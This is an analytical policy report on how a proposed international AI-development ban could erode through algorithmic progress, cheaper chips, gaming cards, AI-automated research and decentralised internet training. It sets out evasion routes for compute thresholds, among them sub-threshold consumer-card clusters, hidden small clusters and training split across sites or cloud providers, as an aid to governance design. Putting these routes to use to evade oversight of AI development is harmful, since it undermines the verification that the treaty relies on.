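Suppose that, until the ban, research grew 2.3× a year and the compute needed for a given capability fell 6× a year. Then r, which measures the returns to research, would be about 2.1, towards the upper end of Tadepalli's interval, and each doubling of research would have cut the compute needed about fourfold. Because most of the work would be recent, all the research up to the ban would equal only about 1.2 years of work at the latest pace. One more year at that pace would nearly double the total, but the tenth year would add only 10% to the total by then.

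| Research effort during the ban | Fall in compute needed, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.3× a year | 6× | 6× | 6× | 6× |
| Stays where it was when the ban began | 3.6× | 2.2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Drops to a tenth | 1.19× | 1.17× | 1.14× | 1.10× |

These numbers are only illustrative. They are calculated as if staff produced all the progress, although compute for experiments grew at the same time, and a ban would cut both. The calculation also leaves out duplicated work among researchers. If there is a lot of duplication, losing nine out of ten researchers would slow progress less than the table suggests. Still, the calculation shows that stopping growth in research would slow progress a lot over a decade, even if nobody lost their job.

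*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes that under MIRI's treaty hardware would improve by about 6% a year and software by 50%, while investment would grow by 3%. These rates are Rahman's judgements, made after corresponding with the treaty's drafters. The treaty aims to stop software progress, so the 50% allows for leaks and evasion. Software progress at that rate would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 7.6-fold over five years, compared with 32-fold if research effort stayed constant and about twofold if it fell to a tenth.

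Whether a cut to a tenth is realistic depends on how well states could restrict research and check one another. Scher and colleagues think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. They worry more about sudden jumps than about the average rate of progress. If progress is steady, governments can see the treaty weakening and respond, but a single invention on the scale of the transformer might come with little warning. They also admit that their agreement would not be robust to an approach other than deep learning that needed far less compute.

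### Data and stronger models

A ban would have less effect on the supply of training data. Rahman notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP or more would need tens of trillions of distinct tokens, more than anyone has gathered from the open web. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about two trillion. Developers could also keep using existing models to improve their data, since MIRI's treaty would still let people run them.

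The supply of stronger models would stop growing when the ban began. Once small models trained on the output of the best existing models had caught up with them, developers would have nothing better to copy unless someone broke the ban.

### When one input cannot replace another

How much a shortage of experiment compute matters depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for it. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

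Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In Forethought's version, Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α sets the weight of each. ρ describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of one caps the pace of progress, however much there is of the other.

Forethought's main example holds compute at K = 1, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. As labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would speed up progress only about 30×. At ρ = −0.4, a value Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing, the ceiling is about 6×. Economic estimates of ρ range from roughly −1 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between 2× and 100×.

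Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI. They come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they cover increases in the number of workers but not in their intelligence. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

People developed this argument to ask whether AI could speed up its own development if research labour grew explosively while compute stayed fixed. A ban would do roughly the reverse, cutting compute while many researchers remained. The same formula covers this case, and a value of ρ that limits an intelligence explosion also makes a cut in compute more effective at slowing progress.

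Attempts to measure ρ for AI research have given contradictory answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If research progress depends on total research compute, staff and compute replace each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, or ρ ≈ 0.6. If it depends on the number of experiments near frontier size, the elasticity is about zero, and extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

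| Assumption | Pace of progress after a 10× cut in compute | After a 100× cut |
|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced (ρ ≈ 0.6) | 46% | 35% |
| Forethought's example (ρ = −0.2) | 28% | 6% |
| Not replaceable at all | 10% | 1% |

The table assumes equal weights and a constant amount of research labour. Whitfill and Wu's data are too limited to show which row is right. They had 27 observations from four companies, and they estimated each company's research compute as a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Even in the case most favourable to evaders, a tenfold cut in compute would halve the pace of progress, and restrictions on researchers would slow it further.

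### If AI can do the research

The calculations so far assume that researchers are people, who are scarce and take years to train. A model that can do research can be copied in minutes, so limiting research labour would be much harder if such models existed before the ban.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's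 main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic compiled the index from its own records and, as Tadepalli notes, publishes only the totals for its 378 categories of work, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. The share of work Claude does also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35× faster. Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80% of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

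Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that benchmark results like these cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or people. In his model, this requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do each task with less and less compute, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Rapid gains in one cannot make up for slow gains in the other. If AI cannot do some essential tasks, the people doing them limit the pace of progress. If AI can do every task but needs a lot of compute for each, there is not enough compute for all the research.

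He measures each trend so that a value above 1 is fast enough. The growing share of tasks scores 3.45, and the falling compute per task scores 1.07, which is barely enough. Both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and that need could stop the acceleration on its own. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms improve 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

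A ban could fail even without such acceleration. If AI systems merely replaced the researchers a treaty had removed, progress would move from the table's bottom row back towards the middle one. Running these systems takes little hardware. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can run on a single cluster of a few GPUs. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could just about hold one of these models.

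Governments could not reliably undo this by ordering the model's deletion. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. He concludes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their work.

This is why Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. After that point, inspectors would have to control what people run as well as what they train, which is much more invasive. AI could also find more efficient algorithms to make up for the missing hardware. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for when AI research will be automated.

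Nobody has measured how much research a few hidden copies of a model could do. In 2026 they would still need people to supervise them, and 16 chips could run far fewer copies than the 30,000 agents at Anthropic. Their experiments would need the same chips, so running the copies would leave less chip time for testing their ideas. An evader with several hidden clusters could ease that conflict, but each extra site would raise the risk of detection.

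## How fast chips improve, and where that stops

Even if a ban stopped every researcher from improving algorithms, chip makers could still weaken it by selling better hardware. Hardware improves in price-performance, measured in FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, and in energy efficiency, measured in FLOP/s per watt. The two have risen at similar rates, but they weaken a ban in different ways.

### Price and power

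According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated price-performance by dividing the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. The data cover only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run trend of 32% a year since the early 2010s, or a doubling about every 2.5 years.

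The figures for energy efficiency are less consistent. The same overview says that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and double their efficiency every 2.7 years, but doubling every 2.7 years is only 29% a year. The 40% matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which gave a doubling time of two years. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, an improvement of 32% a year. The rate seems to be between 30% and 40% a year.

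Some past gains in chip speed cannot happen again. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second rose only about 20% a year, and that the rest of the improvement came from circuits built for matrix multiplication and from shorter number formats. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so they have little or no room to go lower. Shorter numbers also would not help anyone evade MIRI's training threshold, because the draft treaty counts a 4-bit operation as a full operation.

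Cheaper chips bring a given training run within reach of more people. More efficient chips shrink the building, cooling equipment and electricity supply that inspectors look for. On the drafters' assumptions about speed, about 32 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, in one year.

| To perform 10^24 FLOP in a year | H100s at their 2025 price | After 5 years of progress | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
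| Cost of the chips | $820,000 | $110,000–210,000 | $15,000–50,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 32 kW | 6–9 kW | 1–2.5 kW |

The table extends the trends above, using the slower and faster rates for the two ends of each range. After ten years, the chips would draw about as much power as one or two microwave ovens and cost no more than a car.

Cheaper chips would also give regulators a reason to raise the cluster threshold, just when better algorithms gave them a reason to lower it. Few individuals own 16 H100-equivalents today, which cost about $420,000. If computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, the price of that much computing power would fall to $57,000 in five years and $8,000 in ten. By then the rule would cover many people who had no interest in training AI.

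AI chips' power draw follows spending more closely than it follows computing speed. Price and energy efficiency have improved together, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as many watts as it used to. Inspectors who can find a 10-megawatt site can therefore find a chip purchase of roughly $260 million, but that amount of money buys more computing power every year.

Chips improve much more slowly than algorithms. At 49% a year, chips would become about 7 times better value in five years, while algorithms improving 6× a year would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 7,800-fold. Hardware matters more if a ban on research slows that progress. Rahman assumes software would improve by 50% a year during a ban, and chips improving at their present rate would erode the limit about as quickly.

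### A gaming card and an H100

The best consumer hardware is closer to an H100 than you'd expect from its price. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (The FPS Review, *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*) and has 32 GB of memory (NVIDIA, *GeForce RTX 5090*). The RTX 5090 speeds below come from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, and the H100's speed and memory come from MIRI's draft treaty.

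| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.1×10^14 FLOP/s | 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | about $26,000 in 2025 |
| Power | 575 W | about 700 W |
| Speed per dollar | 1.0×10^11 FLOP/s | 3.8×10^10 FLOP/s |
| Speed per watt | 3.6×10^11 FLOP/s | 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s |

Both speeds in the table are for 16-bit multiplications with running totals kept in 32 bits, which limits rounding errors during training. With 16-bit totals, the gaming card reaches 4.2×10^14 FLOP/s. Using its ordinary cores instead of its matrix circuits, it reaches half its speed in the table. An H100 is therefore two to nine times as fast as the gaming card, depending on which of the card's speeds is used.

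The gaming card gives almost three times the speed per dollar and about a quarter of the speed per watt. A cluster of gaming cards would save money, but its higher electricity use would make it easier to detect. These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance depends heavily on software, memory and the links between chips.

Speed limits training more than memory or price does. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a single RTX 5090, at the speed in the table, would take about 150 years. The only ways around this limit are to buy more cards or wait longer.

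Memory is also an obstacle, but there are ways around it. A common training setup keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, so a 32 GB card can train a network of about 2 billion weights on its own, and an H100 about 5 billion. Developers split larger networks across several chips, which have to exchange data constantly. The H100 has a special link for this, with seven times the bandwidth of the standard connection inside a computer, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. The RTX 5090 has only the standard connection. Nvidia could give the RTX 5090 more memory. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* notes that a professional card with the same chip has 96 GB, more than an H100.

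Scher and colleagues also regard memory as less important than operations per second, though they cap both. Their treaty would require monitoring for any cluster with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. It rates chips by speed multiplied by the length of the numbers they process, which makes an RTX 5090 gaming card worth 0.42 of an H100. It would take 38 of these cards to reach the speed cap and 40 to reach the memory cap. At launch prices, 38 cards cost about $76,000, far below the $500,000 that the drafters mention for 16 H100s. A cluster of them would probably count, because the draft says its definition of an AI chip may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI.

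### What physics allows

Chips cannot become more efficient forever. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must release a minimum amount of heat. This is Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, and the minimum depends only on temperature:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, the minimum energy for erasing one bit is about 3×10^-21 joules. An H100 performs about 1.4×10^12 operations per joule, so each operation uses about 7×10^-13 joules, or about 250 million times that minimum.

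Chip makers cannot close most of that gap. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many logic steps. A transistor has to use far more than the minimum energy to switch, or random heat would flip its output. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and some current leaks even when nothing switches.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up these uses of energy for CMOS, the silicon transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7×10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, roughly 200 times the efficiency of microprocessors at the time. If the trend continues, chips would reach that limit around 2039 at 40% improvement a year, or around 2044 at 29%.

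A ban meant to last for decades could outlast gains in chip efficiency, but the limit on those gains is too far away to protect the ban. At 200 times the H100's efficiency, chips with the combined speed of 16 H100s would draw about 56 watts, roughly what a laptop charger supplies. Well before that point, inspectors would be unable to find the chips by their heat or electricity use.

The estimate also doesn't cover price. Chips could get cheaper after their efficiency stopped improving, as factories paid off their equipment and sellers accepted smaller profits. Google's TPU v6e already delivers about 2.6 times as much computation per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays close to production cost while Nvidia's customers pay a large margin. If a ban removed most demand for AI chips, that margin could shrink without any technical progress.

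The estimate does not cover some technologies. Transistors made from other materials, such as carbon nanotubes, might switch with less energy than silicon ones. Analogue chips represent numbers as voltages or currents and can do the arithmetic where the data is stored, which saves the energy of moving it, but noise limits their accuracy. Reversible computers avoid erasing information, so Landauer's minimum does not apply to them. However, they would have to run slowly to save energy, so they would need much more circuitry to match the speed of ordinary chips. None of these technologies is a practical way to train large models today, so they cast more doubt on a forecast for 2050 than on one for 2035.

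MIRI's draft has a small gap in its coverage of analogue chips. It defines AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", meaning those made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Analogue chips do not always need such a fine process, so one made on an older line might fall outside the definition. But the draft would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, which might stop such a chip from being developed.

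### If chip production stops

A ban could stop chips from improving before physical limits do. MIRI's proposed treaty would let AI chip production continue under monitoring but halt it at any factory inspectors could not track. The United States and China could also cap yearly output, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. A separate article of the treaty covers research into making AI chips and designing better ones. Scher and colleagues keep a complete production ban in reserve in case monitoring fails or too many chips are smuggled.

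The largest gains would stop with the next generation of chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a design process that takes a year or more at companies with tens of thousands of employees. A treaty would have to cover designs already finished when it began, or one more generation could reach the market.

The H100 roughly shows what happens when factories keep producing the same design. Its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, buyers got about 8% more speed per dollar each year, far less than the 49% for the market as a whole. The 8% is close to the 6% a year that Rahman assumes for hardware under MIRI's treaty. If production stopped entirely, prices might well rise, since buyers would compete for a fixed stock. Existing chips would also stay useful for longer, because nothing better would replace them.

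It is less clear how much engineers could still gain on an unchanged manufacturing process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, the RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090, but its chip is 22% larger, so almost all of the gain came from using more silicon. The 4090, which moved to a newer process, had been 132% faster than its predecessor. But Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell data-centre chip made on a refined version of the H100's process, offers 2.3 times the H100's price-performance. Chips could therefore still improve a good deal if factories were frozen but design was not.

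Consumer electronics are harder to freeze. MIRI's draft does not restrict trade in non-AI chips between members, so phones, computers and games consoles would stay on sale, and their makers would still want better chip factories. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of ordinary graphics cards doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a $2,000 gaming card would match an H100's speed three to six years after the RTX 5090's launch. A freeze that exempted such cards would let the hardware that is hardest to monitor keep improving.

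The two industries also share equipment. Fortune (2026) reports that AI chips and other chips are often made on the same production lines, and the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for phones, cars and consoles. Demand for AI chips pushed up prices in those markets in 2025. Stopping AI chip production would probably free some production capacity and make consumer hardware cheaper.

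Inspectors could easily tell today's AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix circuits. Gaming cards are harder to classify because they have matrix circuits but use a different type of memory, and Scher and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of chip.

### Why a freeze is possible now

Governments could enforce a freeze today because AI chip production depends on so few companies: ASML, TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips use versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. In late 2025 memory was perhaps the main bottleneck, so stopping the three memory companies would stop most AI chip production even if the factories that make logic chips stayed open.

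Huawei's AI chips, about 6% of those made in 2025, are an exception. They come from a separate manufacturing chain that the company developed after American export controls cut it off from TSMC. A freeze would therefore need China's active cooperation. It would also need Taiwan's, although Taiwan could not easily join a treaty led by Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear weapons, where Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

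The draft treaty would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling manufacturing equipment would require American and Chinese consent. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, whereas a factory could keep producing them long after its owner had left the treaty.

They considered the more drastic option of dismantling the supply chain as well as the existing chips. A country that wanted to break the ban might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and do not want to lose the benefits of existing AI.

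In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten judged that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips, because they would have to be too large and too complex, and expected this to hold for the coming years. A new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build. It also needs ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which weigh about 165 tonnes each.

They also expect it to weaken as the compute requirement falls, because a smaller requirement can be met with worse chips. According to Epoch's figures, the H100 costs six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it is about a hundred times as fast. A factory limited to chips like the P100 would have to make about 1,600 to match 16 H100s. If the requirement fell a hundredfold, 16 would be enough. The requirement would fall that far in less than three years at 6×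 a year, or in a little over four at 3× a year. Many more companies can make chips at the 2016 level than at today's.

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres would become a problem before secret factories did, since a factory is larger and easier to find than the computers it supplies. They recommend tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips, so that the advantage lasts longer. They assess only technical feasibility. The legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles to persuading a government to halt one of its most valuable industries could easily be harder to overcome.

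## Training spread over many small sites

A halt to chip production would leave millions of existing chips in use. A cluster threshold controls them only if training a dangerous model requires many chips in one place, where inspectors can find them. Until recently, training any large model did require many chips in one place. But since about 2024, several small companies have trained models on machines in different cities or countries, linked by the ordinary internet.

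Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites joined by ordinary network links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a run distributed only if one organisation coordinates it, and decentralised if a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. The methods are much the same, but a government would have someone to hold responsible only for a distributed run.

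### Why the chips had to be close together

Developers train a model on one batch of data at a time, dividing each batch among many copies of the network. Each copy produces a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for every weight. The copies have to average their gradients before they start the next batch, or they would become different models.

Over the internet this exchange would take far too long. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and went through about 235,000 updates in training. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second, so one exchange would take:

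2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The factor of 2 accounts for each site both sending and receiving. At 8 days per update, the run would take about 5,000 years.

Training a network too large for one chip requires even more traffic, because the chips holding different parts of the network must exchange intermediate results within every batch. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of links inside a data-centre machine at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and of links between machines at tens. A good internet connection is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between machines.

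Every chip also has to wait for the slowest one. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned all the machines, so it could swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy. A network of strangers' computers loses machines every few minutes, some of them permanently.

Large companies can avoid much of this by laying their own fibre between data centres. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-weight model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, where the fibre network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. But even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, and inspectors would be very unlikely to miss it, so this kind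 of training does little to weaken a cluster threshold.

### Training with fewer exchanges

To train a model over the internet, developers make the sites exchange less data. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the sites combine their changes. The copies could train separately for up to 500 batches with only a small loss in quality, and this cut traffic between the sites 500-fold.

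Developers can also shrink each exchange by sending every number with fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed their updates more than 146-fold this way in *Covenant-72B*, on top of the saving from exchanging updates only once every 30 batches.

The other approach is to divide the network itself, so that each participant holds only a few layers and passes compressed results to the next. A gaming card with little memory can then help train a model far too big to fit on it. This approach works better for larger models. When developers widen a network, the traffic between layers grows in proportion to the width, but the computation grows with the square of the width, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

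Post-training is easier to spread out than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts takes most of the chip time, often more than 90% according to *RL Post-Training on Macs* by Pluralis, a company that develops internet training. Each machine can write attempts without communicating with the others. Pluralis had Apple computers write them and used one data-centre chip to adjust the weights. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* used more than 800 machines in a similar way, although later tests suggested that the resulting model did slightly worse than the one it started from. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* announced the release of a 36-billion-weight model that the company had post-trained entirely over the internet.

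MIRI's draft treaty limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, and this is the kind of work that developers can most easily spread over many small sites.

### What it costs

Copies that train separately for a while learn a little less from the same data, and the loss grows with the number of copies. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase adds the same factor, then for n sites:

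extra compute needed = 1.5^(log₈ n)

By this estimate, 64 sites would need 2.25 times the compute, and 10,000 sites about 6 times. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and the real figure for 10,000 sites could be higher or lower.

A second loss comes from chips sitting idle while data moves. Avraham and colleagues got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a well-run set of H100s in one place. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports about 65% of data-centre speed in another experiment. Both figures come from companies that sell or promote the technology, though Avraham and colleagues also released their code.

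### The largest runs so far

Few of these developers publish a FLOP total, but multiplying 6 × weights × tokens gives a fair estimate.

| Run | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3×10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10^23 FLOP |
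| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3×10^22 FLOP |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 FLOP |
| Pluralis-13B | 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5×10^21 FLOP |

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, appears to be the largest decentralised training run by compute. Anyone could join without approval, and a blockchain system scored each participant's updates and rewarded the useful ones. The model did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several common-sense tests. Consilience, also trained over the internet, scored 24% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so using a lot of compute this way does not guarantee a capable model.

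Saying that "anyone" could take part is also an overstatement, since each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent.

Two other projects have claimed records based on the number of weights. 0G Labs (2026) says that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, before Covenant-72B. But the number of weights is a poor measure of how much training a model received. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute, because its developers were testing whether the system worked at that size and stopped after two days to save money.

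Pluralis-8B comes closest to people training a model at home. Its training ran for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Its error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. But the network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 for each trillion FLOP/s of hardware, which implies only about 40 H100s' worth of computing power.

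Much of that power didn't come from volunteers. A copy of the run's public dashboard from May 2026 showed that Pluralis itself was supplying 92% of the computing power, while the contributors supplied the equivalent of two or three H100s. The share may have been quite different in other weeks of the run. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's next run, a systems test of a 13-billion-weight model in September 2026.

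These runs are far smaller than the largest ones in data centres. As of July 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, and about 20,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Companies have disclosed little about how much compute their newest models used, so the real gap may be larger.

Four of the runs in the table used more than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which MIRI's proposed treaty would require approval from inspectors. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty would prohibit a run altogether.

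### How far it could grow

The compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis. Frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that these trends will continue for that long, because it expects developers to run short of chips. In late 2025, the largest active network of this kind, which trained Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of the throughput of a leading data centre. Bandwidth should not be the obstacle, since developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic.

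To estimate how large such a network could become, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects that pooled hardware from many owners. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's work was very different from AI training, so its speed does not translate directly to training. Bitcoin miners, the other comparison, own about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount spent on AI would buy enough chips for a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP, larger than Grok 4's.

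From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that their current growth could last another three to six years, but it expects them to remain behind the frontier this decade. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chip owners would join or what they would want in return. Bitcoin miners are paid in coins they can sell immediately, whereas a share in an unfinished model may be worth nothing.

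The runs published since Covenant-72B have all been much smaller. If training compute grew 20-fold a year, someone should have trained a model with about 2×10^24 FLOP by September 2026. Six months is too short to conclude that the trend has ended, particularly as the later developers were testing new systems. But the growth rate depends on a few projects with limited money, and one expensive run can change it a lot.

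A ban would probably break the trend anyway. These projects recruit in public, publish their methods and raise money from investors (Kryś and colleagues count about $145 million by mid-2025). Under a treaty like the one MIRI proposes, they could do none of that for large models. Their software would survive, but anyone who wanted to use it in secret would have to find their own chips.

### What happens to the cluster threshold

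Kryś and colleagues list four problems that such training creates for governments. Capabilities spread to more groups, especially if the companies that now publish their weights stop doing so. A network without a coordinator may have no off switch, because no single owner can stop it. Developers could divide a large run among several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of it to report, a practice called compute structuring. Small sites are also harder to detect than one big data centre. Kryś and colleagues see benefits too, including training on private data that its owners would never hand over and less power for a few large companies. They take no position on whether the change is good overall.

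Detection matters most for a ban. A cluster threshold assumes that dangerous training happens on large, concentrated sets of chips. Rahman modelled distributed training at larger scales and concluded that regulators can no longer rely on this assumption. The model extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so it is evidence of what may be possible and could be wrong in either direction.

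Spreading a run over more sites makes it less efficient, but by the estimate above even 10,000 sites would need only about six times the compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6× a year, one year of progress makes up for that. Under a ban that slowed research, making up for it would take several years.

Distributed training doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer has to obtain, and Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay useful for that reason. At the speeds MIRI's drafters assume, a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 16,000 H100s for a year, before counting any efficiency lost by spreading them out. Somebody has to buy, power and maintain those chips wherever they are, and registries would make it hard to buy them unnoticed.

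MIRI has also changed its definition of a cluster. The original draft already made distributed training on undeclared chips illegal, because machines working jointly on a task counted as one cluster. This was hard to enforce because each small site would look legal on its own. The drafters had relied partly on the 25-gigabit limit for links between machines because they believed slower links were impractical for training. Nearly all home connections are slower than that limit.

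MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit, under which a site would also need monitoring if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. A site has to hold its part of the model in memory while training it. Some chips have more memory for their speed than others, so under the old rule a site could stay within the speed limit and still have a lot of memory.

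MIRI estimates that the new limit would make a secret run considerably more expensive and force the organiser to use many more sites, which would mean more technicians who might report the operation and more places for inspectors to visit. MIRI describes the loophole as closed, but its estimate only supports the claim that evasion would be more expensive and riskier. The limit would also affect some owners who only want to run large models, because that takes a lot of memory too.

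Before these runs, several specialists thought governments had little to worry about yet. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, considered frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even by combining several locations, and governments could track their purchases. But the article warned that reinforcement learning might change this, because it needs less communication.

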